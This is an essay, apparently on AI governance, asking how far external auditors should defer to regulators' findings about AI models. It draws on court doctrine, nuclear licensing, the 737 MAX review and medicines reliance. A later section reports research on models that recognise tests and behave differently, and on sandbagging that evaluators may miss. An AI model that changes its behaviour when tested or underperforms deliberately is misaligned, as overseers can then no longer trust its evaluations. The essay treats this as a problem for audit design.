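In *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science* (2021), Donald Elliott argues that O'Connor's remark about the frontiers of science is backwards. Settled science limits what an agency can plausibly conclude, but where the science is unsettled, the agency has to fill the gaps with policy, so judges should question it harder. New science is also more likely to change, so it is important to record what the agency believed and why, so that someone can reopen the decision later. This reasoning fits AI models well because developers often change them within months of a test.

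Elliott also thinks the remark has weak support. Three years earlier, the Court had reviewed findings at the frontier of science under the ordinary standard, and no court has since explained how "most deferential" differs from plain deference. He doubts that the NRC's question was at the frontier, because scientists had long understood the dangers of radiation. The open question was whether engineers could build a store that would last 10,000 years, and decades later the United States still had no permanent store.

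His most worrying example is a 2008 case in which a widow sought compensation after her husband, who had been exposed to radiation at a government facility, died of cancer. The Department of Labor used a computer program to estimate whether radiation had probably caused the disease. The widow argued that this cancer was so rare that hardly anything else could explain it, but the department refused to consider its rarity. The appeals court upheld the refusal by citing *Baltimore Gas*, without addressing her argument, although nothing in its opinion showed that the department had special expertise in radiation and cancer.

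Extra deference also gives agencies a reason to present policy choices as science. Elliott, who was general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1989 to 1991, recalls that the lawyer who wrote up the agency's reasons was almost never in the room when its head made the final decision. This is one insider's memory of one agency, but it gives auditors a reason to read more than an institute's published summary, because the people who ran the tests may have put their conclusion differently.

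Hammond agrees that extra deference is hard to justify, but finds that it does less damage in practice. She says the Supreme Court has not cited *Baltimore Gas* for this point since *Marsh*, and that most lower courts that cite it still examine the challengers' arguments. Elliott himself accepts that judges rubber-stamp agency decisions less often than in the 1980s. Hammond prefers the ordinary test, which requires an agency to explain, for example, why it credited one study over another. She warns that many lawsuits about bad science come from people who dislike the policy, and that judges who get the science wrong damage their own standing.

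The two scholars' views are closer than they appear. Elliott wants judges to check that the agency considered the issue in depth, explained itself, had reasonable scientific support and documented its basis, without choosing between scientific theories themselves. With the institute's report and logs, an auditor could make all four checks on the break-in finding in a few days.

### Deference on facts after *Loper Bright*

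Under *Chevron*, a 1984 case, American judges also accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court left the arbitrary-and-capricious test in place for facts and policy. Less than two months later, a federal appeals court upheld an EPA limit on emissions of ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. According to Foley Hoag's *Some Evidence That Deference To Agency Technical Decisions May Survive Loper-Bright* (2025), the judges gave EPA's scientific analysis an "extreme degree of deference" and did not mention *Loper Bright*.

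If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, judges would therefore probably decide for themselves what the Act means by an imminent catastrophic risk, but defer to the Commerce Department on whether a particular model can break into networks. Legal and technical questions are not always easy to separate. In 2023, before *Loper Bright*, an appeals court reviewed the fisheries agency's analysis of how many endangered whales lobster fishing kills. The agency lacked data and had made assumptions that favoured the whales. The judges treated this caution as a legal question, found nothing in the statute that called for it, and set the analysis aside. Hammond criticises the ruling because making cautious assumptions when data are missing is part of an expert agency's job. Official findings on AI often contain similar assumptions, such as an allowance for better prompts and tools in the coming year, and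 lawyers could challenge them in the same way.

Two recent Supreme Court cases show how much the strictness of review can vary. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court voted 5–4 to suspend a plan to cut air pollution that drifts between states. EPA had worked out the controls for 23 states together. Critics asked whether the same controls would make sense if some states dropped out, and the majority thought EPA had not properly answered. The dissenters replied that EPA's method did not appear to depend on the number of states.

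*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A federal agency had produced an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages on the project, but an appeals court ruled that the agency had written too little about the oil wells and refineries the railway would serve. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, holding that judges owe an agency "substantial deference" on how much detail such a report needs.

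The difference may lie partly in what each agency had written down. In the railway case, the agency had explained where its analysis stopped and why, while in the pollution case the majority thought the agency had left a specific question unanswered. If that reading is right, an auditor should worry more about a point the institute never addressed than about one where its answer is debatable.

### The European test

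European judges also defer to the Commission on complex technical and economic questions. They check that it followed the correct procedure, gave reasons, got the facts right and made no manifest error, meaning a mistake serious enough to make its assessment implausible. The Court of Justice made this test more demanding in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for drinks cartons, wanted to buy Sidel, a leading producer of machines that make plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the purchase because it predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to win over the bottle market. A lower court annulled that decision, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had gone beyond looking for a manifest error.

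The Court of Justice rejected the appeal. It accepted that the Commission has some latitude in economic assessments, but held that judges must establish whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant to a complex situation, and can support the conclusion. The quality of the evidence was especially important because the Commission was predicting a distant and uncertain chain of events. Unlike O'Connor, who had thought judges should defer more when a prediction is uncertain, the European judges demanded better evidence, which is close to Elliott's position.

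The institute's 200 failures would probably pass the European checks on accuracy and consistency. The conclusion "cannot break in" would be hard to justify under the other checks, because the tests had a one-hour limit and used an older version.

The judges have more power over the Commission's fines, including those under the AI Act, because they can change the amount even if the Commission made no legal error. This full review covers only the amount. If the Commission fined an AI provider based on a finding about its model, the judges could change the fine, but they would presumably review the finding itself under the *Tetra Laval* test. The AI Office's enforcement powers are too new for a court to have settled this.

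### Whether the rule changes who wins

The choice of deference rule seems to have had little effect on how often American agencies win in court. An analysis drawing on about 500,000 published federal decisions found that agencies won around 60 per cent of the time in the appeals courts both before 1937, when judges mostly interpreted statutes for themselves, and under *Chevron*. Comparisons of the years just before and after each change of rule, allowing for different judges and agencies, also show no consistent rise in agencies' success rate.

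Other figures appear to contradict this. In a sample of appeals court cases from 2003 to 2013, agencies won about 20 percentage points more often when judges applied *Chevron* than when they applied an older rule that gave an agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. But judges had some choice of rule, and they may have chosen *Chevron* in cases the agency would have won anyway.

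These figures are all about how courts interpret statutes, so they are only indirect evidence about deference on technical facts. Deference can also have a real effect without changing how often agencies win, since an agency that expects it may take bolder positions and lose as often as before. Still, judges have a few clerks, no scientific staff and many cases, so siding with the agency is often the easiest course under any rule. Auditors work under deadlines too, and a strict standard in an audit contract may change little if the auditor has a week and no money for tests.

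### Five questions about the agency's expertise

Judges usually presume that an agency has expertise without checking. *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?*, a paper from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, questioned that habit in October 2025, after the Trump administration had cut staff at many agencies and EPA had proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. It proposes five questions for judges to ask before they give an agency extra deference. The table applies them to the EPA dispute as it stood then and to the institute's finding. The Harvard paper does not discuss AI, so the last column is an adaptation.

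| Question | The EPA proposal | The finding that the model cannot break in |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision call for expertise? | The danger from greenhouse gases does; EPA's policy and legal arguments do not | The model's ability does; whether the remaining risk is acceptable does not |
| Does the agency have that expertise? | EPA had announced the loss of more than 3,700 staff, almost 23 per cent | Does the institute employ people who know how network attacks work? |
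| Did the agency use it? | EPA appeared to rely mainly on five scientists chosen by the Energy Department | Did those people design the test, or properly check a contractor's design? |
| If it departed from its experts' advice, did it have scientific reasons? | The proposal left the role of EPA's own experts unclear | Did the testers write "cannot", or did a manager strengthen their wording? |
| Can others trace how it reached its conclusion? | EPA published a reviewed technical document in 2009 but nothing equivalent for the proposal | Does the report give the model version and the reason for the one-hour limit? |

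An agency that gives a bad answer loses only the extra deference, and its decision still gets ordinary review. The paper suggests that courts could require agencies to certify their technical capacity and briefly explain how they used it. An auditor cannot require this of an institute but can ask for it, and a page or two would cover most of the table's last column.

When an agency relies on outside experts, it is less clear that it has expertise of its own. In a 1980 case that the paper cites, a federal agency admitted hiring consultants because its staff lacked the expertise, then asked the court to defer to its expertise. The judges called this ironic but upheld the decision because the agency had formed its own view of the consultants' advice. The AI Office may face the same objection if it relies on experts it appoints to evaluate a model. If the Office merely repeated their report,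 an auditor could reasonably give the experts' measurements more weight than the Office's conclusion.

The five questions are about the institution and how it worked, so good answers cannot show that a finding is right. An institute could employ excellent testers, follow their advice and document everything, and still be wrong that an hour is long enough.

### Which of the courts' reasons apply to auditors

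Judges defer to agencies on technical facts partly because the agencies know more. That is a weak reason for an auditor with its own testers to defer, unless the regulator had better access to the model. It can still apply in fields the auditor knows less well, as when a firm is strong on computer security but weak on biology.

Judges also defer because they are unelected and Congress gave the decision to the agency. This reason applies even more strongly to auditors, who lack a judge's legal power to annul an agency's action. But it concerns who may decide, so it supports only deference by authority. It does not make the regulator's measurements more accurate, because the number of successful break-ins in 200 runs is a fact, not a decision that a legislature can delegate. The mandate matters most when the evidence cannot settle a question and someone has to choose an assumption, such as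 how much more capable the model will become in a year. If a statute lets the regulator choose, the auditor should use the regulator's figure and can report separately what follows from a different one.

Finally, judges normally review only the evidence that the agency had, and they may not fill gaps in its reasoning. An auditor can run longer tests on the current version of the model, and the results may support the institute's conclusion or undermine it. If the model still never gets in after six hours of trying, for example, the auditor can accept a conclusion that a judge would have sent back for lack of reasons. An auditor that has gathered no new evidence is closer to a judge's position and should be slower to replace the institute's conclusion with its own, although it can still report that the institute's reasons are inadequate.

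Judges can also send a decision back when they find a gap in it, and the agency must respond. Auditors can't require a reply from the institute. A court can therefore stop once it has found the gap, but if an auditor stops there, the developer and the state are left with a doubt that nobody has a duty to resolve. The auditor has to test the point itself or say plainly in its report that the question is open.

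The best argument for deference is that without it, a developer that dislikes an official finding could look for an auditor who will replace it. A developer usually chooses and pays its auditor but does not choose the regulator, so if auditors may freely replace official findings, those findings will count only when they suit the industry. *Baltimore Gas* gives some support for deference. The NRC did not want its licensing boards to weigh the uncertainty about waste again in every case, and the Court agreed that a single general finding was more efficient and consistent. The boards included technical experts and heard evidence, so they resemble auditors more than judges do.

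This argument is weaker than it seems, because the boards were part of the NRC and bound by its rule, whereas an auditor is not part of the institute and no AI law binds it to the institute's findings. Deference would also stop auditors from correcting findings that are too favourable to the developer, as the words "cannot break in" may be. The risk that developers will shop around is better addressed by asking more of an auditor that softens a finding than of one that makes it stricter.

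The best argument against deference is that outsiders take notice of an audit because they expect a second look. Elliott observes that judges earn the same however many hard questions they tackle, so people should be suspicious of doctrines that excuse judges from hard work. An auditor on a fixed fee is also tempted to avoid hard work, and deferring to a favourable finding also pleases the client. Generalist judges check whether an agency's reasons and evidence support its conclusion, so an auditor that employs specialists has no good excuse for doing less, even when it runs no tests of its own.

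The case against deference is stronger for measurements and inferences, because auditors are free of most of the limits that make judges hold back. Auditors can still be wrong, so a firm that replaces an institute's conclusion with its own should be able to answer the five Harvard questions about itself. For example, a firm with good network testers and no biologists might have sound reasons to rewrite the institute's finding that a model "cannot break in", but not its findings about the model's knowledge of viruses.

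## How reviewers in nuclear power, aviation and medicines limit what they re-examine

The bodies that review regulators' work in nuclear power, aviation and medicines employ engineers and scientists, but they re-examine only part of what reaches them. One reason is that redoing a regulator's work can take as long as the original work did. External auditors face the same problem, so these reviewers' limits suit auditors better than the courts' rules do. Judges leave technical findings alone partly because they have no staff who could check them.

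### Nuclear power: checking the staff's work without redoing it

When a company applies to build a reactor in the United States, technical staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) study the application and write a safety evaluation and an environmental impact statement. The law also requires a hearing before the NRC grants a construction permit, even if nobody objects. Congress introduced this requirement in 1957 because the NRC's predecessor promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, generally issued permits without a public hearing, and kept its safety evaluations from the public.

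In 2005 the chief judge of the NRC's licensing boards, which ran many of these hearings, asked the agency's commissioners how thorough a board's review should be when nobody had objected. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2005), known as CLI-05-17, requires boards to decide contested issues afresh and to give uncontested issues a sufficiency review. In that review, the board checks whether the staff did an adequate review and whether their findings have "reasonable support in logic and fact". An outside group granted a hearing on earthquake risk, for example, can't take part in the rest of the case, where the sufficiency review still applies.

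For an uncontested issue, the board works from the application, the staff's reports and the conclusions of an expert advisory committee. It can question witnesses, order the staff to add to the record, attach conditions to the permit or refuse it. But it may not do its own basic research, and it may not second-guess a technical finding unless the staff's review was incomplete or the record does not explain the finding well enough.

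The commissioners' main reason was the amount of work. The chief judge had estimated that a full review of one application would take a board at least 1,000 person-hours, and perhaps twice that for a complicated one. Dominion, one of the applicants, estimated that the staff had spent about 7,500 hours on a draft safety report and 12,000 on a draft environmental statement. The commissioners also accepted that a board is limited in how closely it can examine an uncontested issue, because there is no opponent to point out weak spots.

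A licensing board that reviewed the institute's finding on break-ins could demand the logs and the reasons for the one-hour limit, but it would not run any tests.

The boards had more freedom in weighing a project's costs against its benefits. Environmental law required them to decide the final balance for themselves, while taking the underlying facts from the staff. They could do this because they had the power to authorise the permit, which a private auditor lacks.

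Even the lighter review caused arguments about how much a reviewer may ask for. In two of the cases behind the 2005 decision, the sites at Clinton in Illinois and Grand Gulf in Mississippi, the boards ordered the staff to produce documents and then narrowed their demands when asked to reconsider, according to a later NRC decision. The review also took a lot of staff time. *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster licensing, cites a 2007 finding by an NRC task force that three site-permit hearings had each taken about 2,000 to 3,000 staff hours. For the more recent Hermes 1 reactor, the NRC expected to spend 1,500 staff hours preparing for the hearing, compared with 18,000 on the whole application.

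The commissioners said in 2005 that a board's review of uncontested findings should take far less than 1,000 hours. That figure did not include the time the staff needed to answer the board. An auditor's questions would likewise create work for a testing institute.

### What the NRC changed in 2026

The NRC no longer carries out this sufficiency review for reactors. Under the Federal Register's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), in force since 8 June 2026, the agency will instead hold a public hearing about 30 days after it accepts a complete application, before the staff have done most of their review. An NRC facilitator will run the hearing, and members of the public will have up to three hours to comment, five minutes at a time. They can raise questions for the staff, but nobody at the hearing will check the finished review. Anyone may still ask for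 a hearing to contest a particular issue. The policy covers reactors, not the uranium enrichment plants that the 2005 decision also covered.

The NRC argued that the law requires a hearing but has never required a sufficiency review. It added that Congress had split the old agency's two roles in 1974, that the industry now runs 94 reactors, and that the staff have decades of experience. A 2024 law and a 2025 executive order also require faster licensing, and the NRC expects many new applications. The statement includes no count of the errors that boards found or missed, so it gives little evidence on whether the review was worthwhile.

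The NRC also pointed out that its staff consult the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards as needed, particularly on significant new designs. Winston & Strawn's *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) explains that this committee of technical experts examines safety studies and licence applications and advises the NRC on reactor hazards and the adequacy of safety standards. It does not decide whether to grant a licence. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 had already narrowed the committee's work by cutting its staff and functions to the legal minimum and directing its reviews of permits and licences to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (White House, 2025). PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*, which summarises the notice of the committee's July 2026 meeting, reports that the committee is applying the order and will do other work only if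 the commissioners direct it to.

These changes weaken two checks that used to support each other. In 2005 the boards could rely on the committee's conclusions when nobody disputed them. In 2026 the NRC cited the committee as one reason to drop the boards' check, even though the order had cut back the committee a year earlier. A routine finding that nobody contests may now get little formal scrutiny from anyone outside the staff. The order also gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations, so anyone who cites these arrangements should check the latest rules.

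The NRC's case for dropping the second review of reactors rests on a mature industry and an experienced regulator, and AI has neither. AI looks more like nuclear power in 1957, with a new industry, new government bodies and many unpublished test results. The British and American testing institutes also belong to departments that promote the AI industry. Even if the NRC was right about reactors, its reasons don't support dropping a second review for AI.

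Reviews of AI models would be hard to limit to novel issues. Most frontier models can do something earlier ones could not, so the limit might exclude very little. If developers could decide what counted as novel, the limit might exclude far too much, because they could describe a large update as routine. Aviation had a similar rule for changes.

### Aviation: accepting another regulator's findings

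The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both certify airliners, and a safety agreement between the EU and the United States lets each use the other's work. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency's role in projects the FAA had approved had kept shrinking after the agreement took effect in May 2011.

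The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing almost 350 people in total. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that can push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal surface on its tail.

The FAA then asked experts from other authorities to examine how it had certified the flight control system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) had an independent chair and 28 other members, from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or European authorities. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. The team met for four weeks and spent two of them on Boeing's documents. Export controls and the confidentiality of accident investigations limited what it could see. The FAA did not ask it to review the whole aircraft or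 to advise on when the MAX should fly again.

JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the team's assignment included maintenance, but that it had no maintenance experts and could not reach a conclusion. An audit firm could also state openly which findings it lacks the staff to judge.

One of JATR's most useful findings for auditors is that the FAA and Boeing followed the rule on what to reassess, but the rule left out sensors that MCAS depended on. Boeing had designed the MAX as a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. For such versions, the FAA requires reassessment only of the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. The MAX's angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, were the same as on the previous model, and MCAS did not alter them, so they fell outside the reassessment. Preliminary information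 suggested that both accidents involved an interaction between the sensors and the software. JATR recommended that the FAA also examine unchanged parts that can affect a change.

Suppose the developer in the running example argues that the institute's finding on break-ins still holds because the update improved only the model's ability to write code. The test network and the safeguards have not changed. But writing code is a large part of breaking into a network, so the auditor should ask what the new ability makes possible in combination with everything the developer did not change.

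The team also reported that Boeing employees had made a high percentage of the findings, under a programme that lets companies act on the FAA's behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate work like this, and JATR did not consider it unsafe in itself. But the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, because information about it had reached separate groups in fragments, and the agency could not independently assess Boeing's proposed work on it. JATR also heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA.

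A foreign authority that accepted the FAA's approval of MCAS could therefore have been accepting Boeing's own judgement without knowing it. An AI auditor that accepts a government test result could likewise be relying partly on the developer, if the developer chose the prompts and tools or ran part of the test. The auditor should find out who did each part of the work before giving a finding weight.

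JATR also questioned Boeing's assumption, used in the certification, that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In that time, a mistaken MCAS activation would move the tail surface only a little over one degree, at 0.27 degrees per second. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming. JATR found no studies that supported the guidance, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer response times.

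A reviewer who checked only whether Boeing had followed the guidance would probably have accepted the four-second figure, because the error was in the guidance itself. Similarly, if a standard someday set an hour as the normal length of a break-in test, an institute could justify testing for an hour by citing the standard, but an AI auditor would still need to ask what evidence the standard rested on. JATR warned more generally that an aircraft can comply with every rule without being safe, and the same warning applies to Illinois's yearly compliance audits.

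Boeing had also changed MCAS during certification, extending it from certain high-speed turns to low speeds and making it more aggressive. JATR found that the certification documents did not consistently reflect these changes and that nobody had adequately reviewed the assumptions behind the design. The institute's test of the older version has a similar weakness, except that the institute had no control over the change.

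### What Europe reviewed for itself

EASA reviewed the MAX's design itself rather than just waiting for the FAA to approve Boeing's repairs. Wings Magazine reported that completing this independent review was one of EASA's conditions for letting the MAX fly again. The review went beyond MCAS to cover the entire flight control system, and Insurance Journal (2019) reported that it would include the displays, alerts, air-data systems and autopilot. EASA also ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions.

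The 737 MAX returned to service in Europe in January 2021, after almost two years on the ground. According to AVweb's *EASA Approves 737 MAX Return To Service*, EASA required the same modifications to the aircraft as the FAA had two months earlier. EASA's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* describes software updates, rewiring, pilot training, revised procedures and a test flight without passengers before each aircraft returned to commercial service. Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* reports that Boeing also agreed to address seven further items.

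EASA took a long time to reach an answer similar to the FAA's, but its tests gave airlines and passengers better grounds to trust the FAA's new approval after the earlier one had failed. The two agencies were working on the same aircraft at the same time, so EASA's questions may have influenced what the FAA required. The similar results therefore can't show how much the separate review added.

The timing of EASA's review was a bigger problem than its method. EASA widened the review only after two crashes, although the new software had given it reason to look harder before the aircraft entered service. An auditor would make the same mistake if it reopened an official finding only after an incident. A new version of the model, or evidence that the developer did part of the test behind the finding, would be reason to reopen it sooner.

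### Medicines: relying on an assessment and owning the decision

Many national medicines authorities have too few experts to assess every product from scratch. The WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) supports reliance on other regulators' work as a general principle. In the WHO's definition, as Sillo (2024) presents it, an authority practises reliance when it "takes into account and gives significant weight to" others' assessments in reaching its own decision, for which it remains responsible.

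Recognition goes further than reliance. The authority accepts another regulator's decision itself, usually because it has found that the regulator's requirements meet its own. A relying authority might read a foreign report on a vaccine and conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks at home too, while a recognising authority would accept the foreign approval without repeating that reasoning.

An AI auditor can rely on a government institute's test as evidence for its own conclusion. If it copies the words "cannot break in" into its report because the institute wrote them, it has in effect recognised the institute's conclusion, which nobody has authorised it to do. The auditor can avoid this by giving its own conclusion and explaining what the institute's test contributed to it.

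Unlike a licensing board, a relying authority can reopen any question. It decides where to spend its time, and the WHO encourages it to focus on work that other authorities can't do, such as monitoring medicines for harm after they go on sale and overseeing local manufacturing and distribution. A similar division of labour could suit AI audits. Several reviewers can use an institute's measurements of a model's capabilities, but the auditor is often better placed to examine the developer's arrangements, including who has access to the model, whether the monitoring works and how the developer responds to alerts.

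Authorities can also use documents issued by other authorities, instead of their own inspections, to judge whether manufacturers, laboratories and clinical trials follow good practice, and WHO guidance explains how. An authority that does this still has to know that the documents cover the right site and product. An AI auditor would similarly need to know the exact version of the model, and what tools and safeguards it had during the test.

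Medicines regulators that rely on other authorities need to know whose work deserves weight. WHO experts recommended replacing the older term "stringent regulatory authority" with "WHO-listed authority", as part of a move to a more transparent and robust measure of an authority's performance. Countries can then use a published judgement of an authority instead of making their own. No comparable list exists for AI testing institutes, so auditors have to judge each institute's competence themselves, perhaps with the five Harvard questions about expertise.

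National authorities can register diagnostic tests quickly by relying on an assessment that the WHO has already made. Under the WHO's procedure for this, 41 authorities have signed up and countries have registered 38 products, taking 71 days on average. The IMDRF (2026), a forum of medical-device regulators, also promotes reliance for devices, because products are becoming more complex while regulators' resources are increasingly tight. These sources give good evidence that reliance saves time, but the 71-day average does not measure mistakes. If the first assessment missed a defect, every country that relied on it could miss the same defect.

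### How the limits compare

| Reviewer | What triggers review | What is open | What record it uses | What can result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC licensing board, uncontested issue (for reactors, until June 2026) | Every construction permit application | Whether the staff's review and reasons are adequate | Staff reports, application, answers to questions | Approval, conditions or refusal |
| NRC licensing board, contested issue | An objection that the NRC admits | The issue itself, decided afresh | Evidence from the parties | A ruling on the issue |
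| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, under the 2025 order | A truly novel or noteworthy issue, or a request from the commissioners | Reactor safety | Safety studies and applications | Advice |
| JATR, 737 MAX | A request from the FAA after two crashes | How the FAA certified the flight control system | Briefings and Boeing's documents | Recommendations |
| EASA, 737 MAX | The same crashes | The whole flight control system | Boeing's design changes and EASA's own tests | Approval with required changes |
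| Medicines authority relying on another | A product that another body has assessed | Whatever the authority chooses | The other body's assessment | The authority's own decision |

Only EASA is known to have run its own tests, and it did so after an earlier approval had failed. The others worked mainly from records, so they depended on the regulator or the manufacturer to write down what mattered.

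### What is different about AI

Regulators of reactors and aircraft have written standards, so a reviewer can usually check whether the staff followed them. AI has fewer agreed test methods. There is no settled rule for how long a break-in test should run, which tools the model should have or how hard testers should try to draw out its abilities. An auditor judging whether the institute's test was adequate must therefore supply much of the standard, and two careful auditors could disagree about the same report. Each should state the standard it used, for example that testers should let runs continue until more time brings no further progress.

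AI models also change faster. The NRC staff's review of each site permit in the 2005 cases took about two years, and certifying a major aircraft typically takes around five. A developer can replace a model within months while keeping its name, or give the same model new tools in an afternoon. A finding about an AI model therefore goes out of date sooner, so an auditor has to check whether it still applies before asking whether it was right.

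AI tests, however, can take much less work to repeat. The NRC's commissioners limited the boards partly to avoid duplicating thousands of hours of expert work. Two hundred one-hour runs take about eight days one after another, or an hour if they all run at once. Most of the work is in building the simulated network and checking the results. If the institute shared its network and scripts, an auditor could repeat the test on the current version with far less effort than a licensing board would need to redo a safety evaluation. There would then be less reason to stop at a sufficiency review, at least for measurements.

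The reviewers in nuclear power, aviation and medicines are also public bodies, or work for them. A licensing board can order the staff to add documents to the record, and EASA could keep the MAX out of European service until it was satisfied. A private auditor has no such powers. The WHO's rule on responsibility also works differently for a private firm. A government can hold its medicines authority to account for a bad decision, whereas an auditor has to be held to account through its contract, its licence or the courts.

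Auditors should not copy the NRC's distinction between contested and uncontested findings. Local groups and other outsiders can challenge a reactor, but in an AI audit the party most likely to object is usually the developer, which has little reason to dispute a finding in its favour. Under the NRC's rule, a finding that a model cannot break into computer systems would then get the lighter review, while a finding that it can would get a fresh one. Auditors need grounds for a closer look that don't depend on a complaint, such as a change in the model or a conclusion that the test doesn't fully support.

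## How secrecy and opaque models affect deference

An auditor can spot a changed model or an overstated conclusion only if it knows which model the regulator tested and how. In the running example, the auditor doubts the words "cannot break in" because the institute's report gives the one-hour limit and the model version. If the institute had published only its conclusion, the auditor would have had no particular reason to question it.

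Information can be missing for three reasons. Nobody can fully explain the behaviour of a large AI model, developers withhold information about their models, and regulators and testing institutes withhold their tests, data or reasoning. An auditor may have more or less cause to defer, depending on the reason.

### Why secrecy can argue for deference or against it

A regulator with access to evidence the auditor cannot see is better placed to know, and the auditor cannot make up for that by hiring better staff. If the AI Office has examined a model's weights and the auditor has had only an ordinary customer's access, the auditor should hesitate to replace the Office's view with its own.

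An auditor can give weight to a regulator's knowledge only if it has some reason to think the regulator used that knowledge well. When no outsider can check a finding, the auditor has little to go on except the regulator's reputation, because it cannot tell a careful test from a careless one. An error may then go unnoticed until the model causes harm. A regulator that expects no outside readers also has less reason to write down its assumptions.

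Both arguments can apply to a single finding, as when a regulator examines a model's weights and then refuses to describe what it did with them. The regulator's better access is a reason to defer only to the extent that the auditor knows what that access was and how the regulator used it. The auditor can at least ask for the model version, the kind of access and the names of the organisations that ran the test. A regulator can usually provide these without revealing trade secrets or test questions.

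### When nobody can explain the model

Even with full access to a model's weights, nobody can reliably predict from them what the model will do in a new situation. Reviewers therefore infer its abilities from tests, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this detection ability whose corresponding authors have British government addresses, warns that this could invalidate the measurements behind safety cases. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. In the running example, the model might have held back on the simulated network, or attacked it more freely than it would attack a real company.

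Studies differ on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that artificially changing this awareness changed models' safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. The two results may be compatible, because a model's statements could be a poor guide to what it has noticed. *A Model Organism* also cites evidence that knowledge of tests picked up in training may make a model behave more safely even if it never mentions a test. An auditor therefore can't rule out that test awareness affected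 a finding by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

The model's opacity gives the auditor no reason to defer to the institute, which cannot see into the model any better than the auditor can. It also gives the auditor no reason to substitute its own estimate, since a model that misled the institute could mislead the auditor too. A sensible auditor would narrow the claim and state the doubt. For example, it could write that the model did not break into a simulated network in 200 runs, and that nobody checked whether the model recognised the simulation.

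An auditor can also decline to reach a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Such a refusal leaves a gap in the safety case that counts against the developer.

Access to a model's internals can make tests of its behaviour more reliable. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and the model behaved during a test as it did with real users. The method may work less well on a model that learned to detect tests without anyone intending it. The Commission can demand access to inspect and modify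 a model's state. If its experts have used a method like this, an auditor without such access should still give their result more weight than its own.

### When the developer withholds information

Developers decide much of what outside testers see. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, notes that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 with "limited access to information" that it needed to interpret the results. METR also warned that its method could miss sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance by the model. Uuk, who works on European policy for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, cites later research showing that outside evaluators usually cannot examine a model's internals.

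A developer may also keep an entire model from a public body. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, but gave access to similar American bodies. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published its article. A safety case for a withheld model could cite British findings only about earlier models, which is the weakness the auditor noticed in the running example.

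If a developer has shown a model's internals to the regulator but not to the auditor, the auditor has reason to defer to the regulator's measurements. But the auditor should first ask the developer for the same access. Otherwise a developer could show the internals only to whichever body it expected to be more lenient and leave everyone else to defer to that body.

An auditor that saw more than the regulator should revise the regulator's finding. An Illinois auditor, for example, could learn from unredacted documents that the developer gave the institute a version with fewer tools than the released one. If the developer kept the same information from both, the finding and the audit may rest on the developer's own statements, so their agreement would add little evidence.

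Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as standards for financial audits allow. In an AI audit, this would mean treating the unsupported claim as unproven or probably false, and saying so in the report. This would stop a developer from relying on a favourable official finding while withholding the material an auditor would need to check it.

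### When the regulator withholds its tests or reasons

The US government now keeps much of its AI testing work private. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described reports that the administration had told its testing body, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing assessments of leading models. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* confirmed that the body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that its findings could be altered or muted. An auditor that saw only the official conclusion could not detect such a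 change.

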